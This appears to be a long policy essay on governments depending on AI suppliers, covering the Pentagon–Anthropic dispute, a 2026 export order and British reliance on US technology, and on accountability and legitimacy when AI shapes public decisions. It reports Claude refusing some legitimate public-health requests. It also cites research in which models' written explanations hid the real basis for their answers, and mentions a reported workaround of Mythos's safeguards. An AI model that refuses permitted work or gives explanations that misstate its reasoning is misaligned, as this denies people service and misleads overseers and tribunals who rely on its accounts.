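A government can use some of this leverage against another state by giving orders to a company on its own territory. The company may not want to harm its customer, but it has to obey the law where it is based.

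A supplier's power also depends on where the model runs. If officials reach a model through the supplier's servers, the supplier can change it or cut them off in minutes. On the Pentagon's classified networks, Anthropic could not alter Claude, shut it down or see what staff typed into it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic could affect the Pentagon's use only by changing the next version or refusing to provide one.

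A model can also hinder a government's work without anyone intending it. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic and its partners worked with the agency to fix this, and the court found no sign that the agency suspected malice. But public health staff can have good reasons to ask about dangerous germs, and in an outbreak they might not have time to wait for a fix.

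### How the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract, since Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

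That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for AI tools. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. On 9 January 2026 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every AI contract include an "any lawful use" clause.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. If he refused, Hegseth would declare the company a "supply chain risk", a label that excludes a supplier from sensitive military systems. Hegseth also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, which can compel a company to supply goods the country needs, even though the "supply chain risk" label would treat Anthropic as a danger to national security.

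Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He also said Anthropic would continue serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

The formal designation followed on 3 March, and a memorandum two days later gave the department 180 days to remove Claude. The Pentagon's Emil Michael wrote a four-page justification for the designation, warning that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during military operations. On 4 March he emailed Amodei about a draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

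### How long it took to replace Claude

In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir, which hosted Claude on the military's secure networks, called installing another model "simple". But each replacement also needed security approval, which took longer. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who co-wrote the paper on the aircraft recognition experiments, said that even installing Microsoft Office on those networks "takes months and months and months".

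Staff also had to learn what kinds of mistakes the new model made. Those who had used Claude for months knew which of its answers to double-check. Kahn worried that they would keep looking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones, so automation bias might get worse for a time.

The Pentagon finished the change in about seven months, about a month after its deadline but well under the 18 months that one contractor had thought certification could take. It might have finished sooner without delays by its own staff. Officials told Air Force Times that some staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still building automated tasks with Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to delay, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle.

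### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that officials had violated the company's right to free speech by punishing it for criticising them in public, and had given it no chance to respond first. The law in her case concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system, and she held that Anthropic did not meet the definition. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

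On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in the other case. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and make military operations fail. The court applied a broader law from 2018. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the majority read this law to cover anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its use, even with good intentions.

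Both judges addressed the fact that Anthropic has no access to a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Lin thought this undermined the fear of sabotage, especially since the Pentagon tests each new version before approving it. Katsas replied that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon can't use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber".

Katsas has a point about the technology. Testers can easily miss a change that shows up only in unusual situations, and a department that wants the best models has to keep accepting new ones. But these risks apply to every supplier, including OpenAI and Google, so they are a better argument for thorough testing than for excluding Anthropic in particular.

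Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the 2018 law addressed deception and subversion, and did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes. She also warned that the next supplier would face the same choice between agreeing to the Secretary's demands and risking the label.

The two rulings can stand together. Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order against contractors who deal with Anthropic on unrelated business, while the D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation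 Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* shows that the case was still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Should a government need a company's permission?

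The Pentagon's best argument is that elected officials should decide defence policy. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can pass a law on autonomous weapons, but nobody elected Amodei. If the military has only one suitable model and its maker forbids a lawful use, a private company has in effect set defence policy. The restrictions could also delay the response to an attack. Michael testified that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the restrictions, and an officer with five minutes to respond would not have time for that call.

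Anthropic can reply that nobody has to sell a product for a use they think wrong, and that the customer is free to buy from another supplier. It also knew Claude's weaknesses well and judged the model not reliable enough to choose and kill targets on its own. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes things possible that "existing law was not written to address". A promise to obey the law offers little protection against such uses. For instance, a government may lawfully buy large amounts of data about its citizens. That mattered less when analysts had to read it all, but a model could turn it into a profile of every person in the country.

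These arguments conflict mainly when the government is dependent. A refusal by a supplier the government can replace within a week is just one company's decision not to sell, but it comes much closer to a veto if the switch takes seven months in the middle of a war. The democratic argument therefore gives a military good reason to avoid depending on one supplier, and to leave a supplier whose terms it can't accept. Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose whichever supplier it liked. The argument is a much weaker justification for Hegseth's wider ban, which would have stopped a company that sews uniforms from using Claude to do its accounts.

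Anthropic's argument depends partly on timing. Both restrictions had been in its terms from the start, and its case would be weaker if the company had added them after the Pentagon became dependent. Changing supplier did not end the dispute over the restrictions. OpenAI signed a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting, then added limits on surveillance after a backlash from staff and the public, Scientific American reported.

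### The export order of June 2026

In June a government ordered a model cut off, and the order affected nearly everyone who used it. Anthropic had just released Fable 5 to the public. Mythos 5 had the same underlying abilities but fewer safeguards, and only vetted organisations could use it, mainly to find and fix weaknesses in software.

On Friday 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Amodei that both models were now subject to export controls. According to Axios' *Scoop*, Anthropic needed a licence to provide them anywhere outside the United States, or to any foreign person inside it. An official said another company had claimed it had found a way round the safeguards on Mythos, and that the government had first tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release.

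Anthropic switched off both models for all its customers that night, Americans included. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, explains that the ban on foreigners extended to those living in the United States, including some of Anthropic's own employees. To keep serving Americans, the company would have had to check every user's nationality, which it could hardly do overnight.

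Foreign governments lost access along with foreign companies. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive American networks, also lost access. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which was then arguing in court that Anthropic was too risky to use.

On 26 June the government let about 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models four days later, and Anthropic began to restore access on 1 July. Foreign governments, including close allies, had to wait longer than the chosen American organisations.

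The government's concern came from a report by Amazon. Anthropic disputed the report's importance but trained a new filter that it said blocks the reported workaround more than 99% of the time. It also agreed to give the government early access to its most capable models and to assign research teams to the government's concerns. Other companies noticed, and OpenAI limited the first release of three GPT-5.6 models after talks with officials.

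### Were the users dependent?

The test for dependence, which compares replacement time with tolerable outage, leaves out one thing that differed greatly between the two cases. That is how much notice the customer gets:

time without an adequate service = replacement time − notice

The harm becomes serious when a state goes without an adequate substitute for longer than it can tolerate. The Pentagon took about 30 weeks to replace Claude and had about 26 weeks' notice. If Anthropic had disappeared overnight at the start of the Iran war, the systems that were slowest to switch might have gone without an adequate substitute for months. The Pentagon seems to have expected that it couldn't tolerate this, since Hegseth insisted on continued service from Anthropic while calling the company a security risk. It was therefore probably dependent on Claude for at least some of its work.

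Customers in June had no notice, but most were probably not dependent. Fable 5 had been available for only days, and the order did not cover Anthropic's older models or its rivals' models, so users could go back to what they had used in May. The NSA had a harder problem, because it may not have been able to get an equally good model for finding software flaws. Still, Anthropic had announced the first Mythos model only in April, and the agency had defended networks without one for decades.

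How long the NSA could tolerate the loss depended partly on its opponents. Nextgov notes that Chinese models anyone could download were beginning to show similar abilities. If attackers can find weaknesses in hours, defenders who need weeks are too slow, even if weeks used to be enough. The 18-day order would also have done far more harm if agencies had been using the model for two years instead of having only just begun.

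### Britain's reliance on American suppliers

Britain's exposure is broader, because many of its public services run on American technology and no British court can overturn an American order. *Computer Weekly* reported in November 2026 that ten of the eleven AI tools it examined at the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the British government, relied on American models. Stan (2026) wrote in *Britain's US cloud habit is now a billion-pound risk* that nearly every British public body also depends on the large American cloud companies.

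Such counts show reliance but don't establish dependence. If a drafting tool at the Cabinet Office failed, officials could write their own letters, but a hospital could not so easily work without its patient records.

Using several American suppliers protects Britain against separate breakdowns, but not against Washington restricting them all. Suppose a department uses three suppliers, and each has a 2% chance of breaking down for a whole year. If the breakdowns are independent, the chance of losing all three together is 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02, or one in 125,000. But if there is a 1% chance that Washington restricts all three at once, the chance of losing them all is at least one in 100. To reduce that risk, the department would need a supplier outside American control or a model it could run on its own machines.

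Britain could lose the use of AI servers on its own soil. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026), Britain hosts around 4% of the world's computing capacity for AI but has sovereign control over only about 0.1%. Foreign cloud companies run most of the rest through a "control plane", the software that assigns work to the machines and controls who may use them. If a company or its government restricted access to that software, the machines could be useless to Britain.

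In June the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) criticised the public sector's dependence on a few large suppliers, such as Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, and found the government "worryingly comfortable" with it. In a second report in July, published just after the export order, the committee warned that Britain "may not be able to count even on its allies for access to technologies".

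The case for continuing to rely on American AI systems is strong for drafting tools but much weaker for emergency services or defence. The June order was not aimed at Britain, it ended in under three weeks, and American companies want British customers. Replacing good American systems with worse British ones would make services worse every day to avoid a loss that might never come. In emergency services or defence, however, even a short loss could lead to deaths, and Britain would have little time to negotiate.

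### The International Criminal Court

An American order has already affected the software used by the International Criminal Court in The Hague. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, after it issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. American companies may not provide services to people under such sanctions. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

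Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court itself, and reports differ on exactly how Khan came to be disconnected. One person can replace an email account in hours, but a similar loss would be far more serious for the whole court, which needs its files and calendars every day to hold trials and protect witnesses. In October 2025 the court confirmed that it would move from Microsoft's office software to openDesk, a German package built from open-source programs.

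The case concerns email, but the same American companies now sell AI tools as part of their office software. Microsoft promised European governments in April 2025 that it would go to court to fight any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. Such a promise helps only if the customer can wait for a ruling. After filing its lawsuit, Anthropic waited 17 days for Judge Lin's first order against the government and more than five months for her final decision.

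### What governments can do to suppliers

The American government also had a good deal of leverage over Anthropic. The Pentagon's agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, but Anthropic told the court that the designation and the bans could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers had contacted the company, worried about being associated with it. Most of the leverage therefore came from the government's power to harm Anthropic's other business, a power that no ordinary customer has.

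The export order added to that leverage. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove points out that investors would have to consider the risk of the government turning off the company's models. By the end of June the NSA wanted Mythos 5, and Anthropic needed the government's permission to sell it. This looks more like entanglement than anything in the dispute over the Pentagon contract did.

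The government's need for AI helped it in court. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while the case went on, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon gets "vital AI technology" in wartime. The more a military needs AI, the less willing judges may be to interfere with how it treats its suppliers.

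This leverage could also reduce what the public learns. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may now be more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon. The public knows about the two restrictions largely because Anthropic refused to drop them and explained why. Another company might accept a clause it thinks is dangerous and not say so publicly.

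Smaller states have less leverage, but they could often make better use of what they have. Britain's public sector spends over £26 billion a year on digital technology, enough to interest any supplier. But a senior official told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that there was "serious fragmentation" in this spending, and the committee found the data on it inadequate. A supplier that knows what each department pays has an advantage in negotiations with departments that don't know what the others pay.

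### Does dependence weaken regulation?

A government that can't manage without a company may hesitate to regulate it. Ministers might fear that the company would raise its prices or hold back its best models, and officials who work with its staff every day may come to share its views. Regulators might also delay a penalty that would disrupt hospitals. This is all plausible, but there is little direct evidence of it for AI.

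The American cases are evidence against a simple version of the claim. The Pentagon blacklisted a supplier whose model it was using in a war, and the Commerce Department restricted a model that the NSA was using. But the government let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again while Fable 5 remained unavailable. Its own needs may have shortened the restriction, or officials may simply have thought vetted users were safer. One official had told Axios at the start that the restrictions might last just a few weeks.

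British regulators have also acted against suppliers the state relies on. In July 2025 an inquiry by the Competition and Markets Authority found that competition in cloud services was not working well, and recommended that the regulator investigate whether to use stronger powers over Amazon and Microsoft. Six months earlier ministers had replaced the regulator's chair with a former head of Amazon's British business, because they wanted regulators to do more for economic growth. A government could want that whether or not it depended on the companies' software, though critics could see the appointment as evidence of their influence.

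When a state gives in to pressure from a supplier's home government, it is hard to tell how much its dependence on the supplier contributed. In June 2025 Canada dropped a tax on large technology companies after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Canada sells most of its exports to the United States, so it would have had a strong reason to give way even if its government had used no American software.

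The clearest evidence comes from the European Commission's use of Microsoft 365, a package of office software. In March 2024 the European Data Protection Supervisor, an independent regulator, found that this use broke EU data protection rules. It ordered the Commission to stop certain transfers of data to Microsoft, but let them continue for up to nine months, partly because the Commission needed the software. The regulator said it had taken into account the need not to compromise the Commission's ability to do its work. The Commission and Microsoft changed their arrangements, and in July 2025 the regulator accepted that the breaches had ended.

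## How accountability breaks down when AI shapes a decision

The European Commission changed how it used Microsoft's software because a regulator knew about the problem, could demand details and could order the Commission to stop. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens divides accountability into similar parts and calls the body that a decision-maker answers to a "forum".

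Suppose a council refuses a disabled man a parking permit and he appeals to a tribunal. If an AI tool scored his application, any part of the process can fail:

| Part | In the permit case | How AI can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker | The council refuses the permit | The council says it followed the tool, and the supplier says the council decided |
| Forum | A tribunal hears appeals | The man doesn't know about the tool, so he never raises it |
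| Duty to explain | The council gives its reasons | The reasons leave out the score |
| Questions | The tribunal asks for the evidence | The supplier calls the details a trade secret |
| Judgement | The tribunal decides whether the refusal was lawful | It sees one case, but the fault shows only across thousands |
| Consequences | The tribunal orders a permit, and the council may discipline someone | So many people contributed that none of them seems to be at fault |

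### Hidden use and false reasons

People can't question an official about an AI tool if they don't know it was used. MPs questioned the West Midlands chief constable twice about an invented football match before they or he learned that it came from Copilot. Someone who receives a refusal letter is much less likely to find out that AI played a part in the decision.

The reasons in the letter can also be true without being why the official refused. Say the tool gives the man 31 out of 100. The official sees the score, reads the file looking for grounds to refuse, and writes that the man can walk 50 metres. Another applicant who walks just as far scored 80 and got a permit. The tribunal will consider how far the man can walk, but it will never hear about the scores.

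If a language model writes the reasons for a decision, they may not describe how it reached its answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the right answer was always (A). The models then often chose (A) on new questions where it was wrong, and their step-by-step explanations hardly ever mentioned the pattern. Companies have since replaced those models, but a model's explanation is still text that it generates, so a tribunal shouldn't treat it as a record of the model's computation.

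### Too many people to blame

If the refusal was wrong, the tribunal may struggle to find anyone at fault. The official followed the score. Her manager bought a tool that had passed its tests, the supplier told users in its manual to check every result, and the company that trained the underlying model had never considered its use for parking permits. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this difficulty "the problem of many hands" in 1980.

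The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that machines that learn may cause some harm that is nobody's fault. People normally bear blame for what they could control or foresee, but neither the makers nor the users of such a machine can fully predict what it will do.

Matthias is probably right about some errors, but a state can make someone answerable without proving that they were morally to blame. Bovens describes two common ways to do this. One holds the head of an organisation responsible for everyone below them, and the other holds the organisation itself responsible. A head of department who could have refused to buy the tool has some reason to accept responsibility. It would be much less fair to blame an official who has two minutes for each case. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that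 absorbs the force of a crash.

### The Post Office Horizon scandal

Horizon was accounting software, not AI. The scandal matters here because British courts trusted a computer's figures and the defendants had no good way to check them.

The state-owned Post Office began installing Horizon, which Fujitsu supplied, in 1999. Sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who run branches, recorded their sales on it, and it calculated how much cash they should have. If they had less, they usually had to pay the difference. But the software had bugs. In 2015 a sub-postmaster in Scotland was recording the arrival of £8,000 when the screen froze, so she pressed Enter several times, and Horizon recorded the money four times:

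false shortfall = (4 × £8,000) − £8,000 = £24,000

The Post Office investigated the shortfalls and brought most of the prosecutions itself, although it was the supposed victim. The BBC reports that more than 900 sub-postmasters were wrongly accused, while The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* puts the number wrongfully prosecuted at about 1,000.

The law made these cases hard to defend. A 1984 act required prosecutors to show that a computer was working properly before they could use its records, but Parliament repealed that rule in 1999. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that courts have since presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. A sub-postmaster could challenge the presumption, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held most of the evidence she needed.

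Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, stood trial in 2010, accused of stealing about £74,000. Her lawyers suspected Horizon and repeatedly asked for records of its faults. Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer, gave evidence for the prosecution, and the jury convicted her. She was pregnant when she went to prison. In 2013 a barrister advised the Post Office that Jenkins had failed to tell courts about bugs he knew of. The Post Office did not pass this advice on to Misra, whose conviction stood until 2021. Jenkins later told the public inquiry that nobody had properly explained an expert witness's duties to him.

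The courts learned what was wrong only after 555 claimants sued together, with enough money to hire technical experts, and obtained Fujitsu's internal records of errors. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled that bugs had caused false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely. Someone defending a single case could hardly have proved this. Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the public inquiry, concluded in 2025 that senior people at the Post Office had known, or should have known, that the system could make errors.

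In 2024, Parliament passed a law quashing hundreds of convictions. Lloyd (2026), in *Post Office scandal*, reports that the government had settled 87% of claims by October 2026, and gives a figure of more than £1.7 billion. People wrongly prosecuted have until next summer to apply. The Department for Work and Pensions also prosecuted about 100 sub-postmasters for benefits fraud, with the Post Office's support. Critics quoted in Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) say the department has been far too slow to review those cases.

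The people and companies responsible have faced few consequences. In June 2026 MPs were still urging Fujitsu to make an interim payment "immediately", according to Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*. The police were waiting for the rest of the inquiry's report before recommending charges, and it would not be published before September 2026, according to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*. The Post Office has also found Horizon hard to replace. That June it delayed signing the contract for a new system for the third time (Computer Weekly's *Post Office delays signing Horizon replacement for third time* (2026)). It needs Fujitsu to keep thousands of branches open, so it can't easily punish the company by ending the contract.

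### Should courts still presume that computers work?

The Ministry of Justice sought views on the presumption from January to April 2025. It does not appear to have published a decision, so the presumption still seems to apply. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* calls for urgent reform and argues that the presumption rests on mistaken conclusions by the Law Commission, which advises on changes to the law. EMM Legal's *‘Hard Cases Make Bad Laws’* warns that reform could be one of the biggest changes to prosecutors' obligations in a generation. If prosecutors had to prove that every breath-testing device and phone company computer was working, many sound cases could become slow and expensive.

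The presumption suits AI even less than it suited Horizon. Lawal, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence*, call it "simply outdated", because criminal justice now uses probabilistic systems such as facial recognition. Suppose such a tool wrongly matches one in 10,000 innocent faces, and the police search 100,000 photographs. It will produce about ten false matches while working as intended. The court needs to know the error rate, which it can't learn by presuming that the computer was working. Parliament could keep the presumption for simple devices and require prosecutors to show test results for complex ones.

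### What governments disclose

Britain has a public register meant to prevent hidden government use of AI. All departments and arm's-length bodies have had to follow its standard since February 2024, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025). The same minister said in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026) that the register covers tools that "significantly influence decisions or interact with the public". Some records are useful, such as the one for Consult, the government's tool for sorting consultation responses.

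But Mark and Morison (2025), in *Governing AI Decision-Making*, found only a little fairly basic information in the British register. They also cite Dutch auditors, who found that their country's public register listed just 5% of the AI systems that government bodies had reported to them.

A register of tools also shows little about how staff use a general chatbot. Thomas (2026) reports in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* that the Ministry of Defence does not centrally track the use of AI in its policy documents and leaves individual staff to check what the tools produce. If a minister relied on a false claim in such a document, the ministry might have to ask everyone who worked on the document whether they had used AI.

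MPs who want to know which models the government uses may have to ask one department at a time. In November 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked at least two departments whether they used any open-weight model (one that users can download and run themselves) from a Chinese developer. The Department for Work and Pensions said it did not (UK Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2026)). The Foreign Office gave a narrower answer, that it did not make such models "available to staff on our cloud platforms" (UK Parliament's *China* (2026)). The wording may be innocent, but Spencer would have to ask another question to find out whether a supplier uses such a model inside a product that the Foreign Office buys.

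American agencies are disclosing more AI systems but often leave out the most important information. For high-impact uses, they have to report on pre-launch testing, impact assessments, monitoring and appeals. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses in full operation in 2025 lacked some of this information. A blank field doesn't prove that the agency skipped a test, and agencies had until April 2026 to put the safeguards in place, so some were probably still working on them. But when the testing field is blank, a person harmed by the system can't tell whether it was tested.

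Some agencies deliberately withhold details. Mark and Morison report that France's family benefits agency at first refused to release its code for scoring claimants because this would "give fraudsters the keys". The US Internal Revenue Service won't disclose the training or method behind a model that selects tax returns for audit. The worry about fraud is reasonable, since people who know exactly what triggers an audit can avoid triggering one, but it doesn't justify withholding the details from a judge or an auditor, who can examine them in private. In 2020, a Dutch court struck down SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud, partly because the government had kept its indicators secret.

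Working closely with suppliers may make disclosure harder. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* notes that British officials describe some partnerships with AI companies as "collaborations" rather than "procurement". Partnerships described this way might not be subject to the disclosure conditions that departments normally write into purchase contracts.

### European and British rules on automated decisions

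Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. A government can often use the last exception because it can pass the law. It might also argue that the article does not apply because an official approved each decision.

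The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that second route in December 2023. A German bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor credit score for her from SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the bank made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise SCHUFA could deny having made a decision while the bank claimed not to know how the score was calculated.

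The same reasoning should cover a risk score that a benefits agency buys from a company. But the court did not define "strongly". Officials who follow the score in 99 of 100 cases surely draw strongly on it, while those who follow it in 60 might not. In February 2025, the court held in a second case that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach an automated decision about them. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the details to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

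The EU's AI Act adds duties for uses it classes as high-risk, which include many decisions on benefits, asylum and policing. As Laux and Ruschemeier explain, suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them, and the organisations using them must assign oversight to people with the right skills. Public bodies must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights and register their use of it. They must tell people when a high-risk system helps make a decision about them, and in many cases explain its role if asked.

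These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027. Public authorities have until August 2030 to comply for systems already on the market before the rules apply, unless the design changes significantly. Even then, the public won't be able to see the register's entries for police, asylum and border control. A system that only does preparatory work for a decision, such as summarising a case, can also avoid being classed as high-risk if it does not profile people, even though a poor summary can determine the outcome.

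Britain kept the GDPR's rule on automated decisions after leaving the EU, but relaxed it with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now automate most significant decisions if they tell the person affected and let them comment, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. A stricter rule still applies to decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, so it would cover the decision on the disabled man's parking permit if the council fully automated it.

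The British rules apply only if a decision had no "meaningful human involvement". That wording is better than "solely", because a council can't avoid the rules by having someone click "approve" without looking. But to show that the official's involvement wasn't meaningful, the man would have to find out how long she spent on his file and whether she ever rejects the tool's advice, and he doesn't have the council's records. Laux and Ruschemeier point to a related difficulty in Europe, where proving that automation bias affected a decision can be almost impossible if nobody knows what the right decision would have been.

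### How two words changed the American rules

In 2024, American agencies had to give details of an AI system's risks if it could "control or significantly influence" an outcome that affected people's rights or safety. In 2025, the Trump administration changed the test to whether the AI's output is the "principal basis" for the outcome.

Suppose a federal agency gives grants to people whose homes have flooded. An AI tool rates each application "consistent" or "doubtful", and an officer looks at the rating and the file before deciding. Among applications with equally good evidence, officers refuse 10 in 100 of those rated consistent and 40 in 100 of those rated doubtful. The doubtful rating is therefore why 30 in every 100 of those applicants don't get a grant.

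The tool significantly influences the outcome, so the 2024 wording covers it. Under the 2025 wording, the agency can say that the officer's reading of the file is the principal basis for the decision, since officers approve most of the doubtful applications. The agency then no longer has to report how it tested the tool or how an applicant can appeal, although the same people still lose their grants.

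So far the change seems to have had a limited effect. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years. Of about 207 that agencies had flagged as risky in 2024, 175 kept the equivalent label and 32 lost it. More than half of those 32 lost it because the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice, including some that help sort threats at FBI field offices. Eight other uses gained the label, and the total number flagged rose from 351 to 445.

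The narrower wording, "principal basis", is a poor way to separate dangerous tools from harmless ones. A summary is rarely the principal basis for a decision, but an official who reads it may never learn of a fact it left out. Some limit is still sensible, because almost any search tool influences decisions to some degree, and an agency that has to assess hundreds of harmless tools may assess the dangerous ones badly. An agency could set the limit by measuring how often outcomes change when officials don't see the AI's output, and report the tools that change many of them.

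### Is software easier to question than an official?

In *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (2019), Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argue that machine learning need not make government less accountable. American law requires agencies to give adequate reasons, they write, but has never required them to reveal every step of their thinking. An agency can meet this requirement by disclosing what an algorithm is meant to predict, what data it uses and how well it performed in tests. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, argues that investigators can also ask an algorithm's operators to run it again with one fact changed. Investigators can't test an official's decision this way, and the official may not know her own motives or may lie about them.

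Suppose the tribunal suspects that the council's tool marks down applicants from one district. It could order the council to run 2,000 old applications again with only the postcode changed. If 90 results change, the postcode affected 4.5% of the applications. If officials had made those decisions, the tribunal would have to look for a pattern in files that differ in many other ways. The tribunal could also have the man's own application run 20 times. If a language model rejected it 7 times and accepted it 13 times, he would have strong evidence that his refusal was partly luck.

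These tests are possible only if the council has recorded the application as the tool received it, the instructions, the model version and the output. The council also needs to be able to run that version again, which may be impossible if the supplier has withdrawn it. An open-weight model that the council stores itself avoids this. A simple postcode test can still miss discrimination if the tool uses other facts that differ between the districts, such as the name of a doctor's surgery.

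Investigators must also be able to obtain the records. Fujitsu had recorded many of Horizon's errors for years, but that did not help Misra's lawyers in 2010. A tribunal therefore needs the power to order tests and the money to pay an expert. A poor applicant can't provide either, so a public auditor would have to test the tool regularly without waiting for an appeal.

Even a complete record of what the software did covers only part of the decision. The income averaging in Australia's Robodebt scheme was simple enough for anyone to check by hand, yet the scheme ran for years after lawyers had warned about it. The royal commission had to question ministers and officials under oath to find out why.

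## Whether decisions shaped by AI can be legitimate

Even if a tribunal established exactly how an AI tool scored a disabled man's application for a parking permit, he could still ask what gave the council the right to refuse him that way. That is a question about legitimacy in the normative sense. Whether he and his neighbours believe the council has that right is a separate question, about legitimacy in the descriptive sense, and a survey can answer it. The normative question can only be settled by argument, and philosophers and lawyers disagree about which argument works.

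### Three sources of legitimacy

People usually defend a government's right to decide in one of three ways. They argue that citizens had a say, for instance by electing the people who made the law; that the procedure was fair and open, so those affected could see what was happening and put their case; or that the results were good. Political scientists call these input, throughput and output legitimacy. Fritz Scharpf used the terms "input" and "output" in his work on the European Union, and Vivien Schmidt added "throughput".

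AI can improve results while weakening the other two. Suppose officials decide 1,000 benefit claims, wrongly refuse 100 people and give everyone written reasons. Half of those 100 appeal and win, so 50 mistakes remain. An AI model decides the same claims and wrongly refuses only 30 people, but it gives no reasons. Only three of the 30 manage to show what went wrong, so 27 mistakes remain. The model's results are better even after appeals, but a person it wrongly refuses has a one in ten chance of getting the decision corrected, compared with one in two when officials decided.

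AI can also reduce citizens' say in government decisions. For example, parliament may have promised a benefit to anyone "unable to work". If a model learns how to apply that phrase from old decisions, neither parliament nor the minister has chosen its meaning.

How much these losses matter depends on what one thinks makes a decision legitimate. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the legal philosopher John Danaher argues that both procedure and results matter, because counting only one leads to odd conclusions. If only results mattered, a court could mistreat witnesses whenever that produced more accurate verdicts. On a purely procedural view, a process that treated everyone with respect would be legitimate even if it clearly led to bad decisions.

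### Danaher's argument

Danaher uses "algocracy" to mean a system in which algorithms collect and organise the information behind decisions, and so limit what people within the system can do. A system can be an algocracy even if no machine has seized power and officials still sign every decision.

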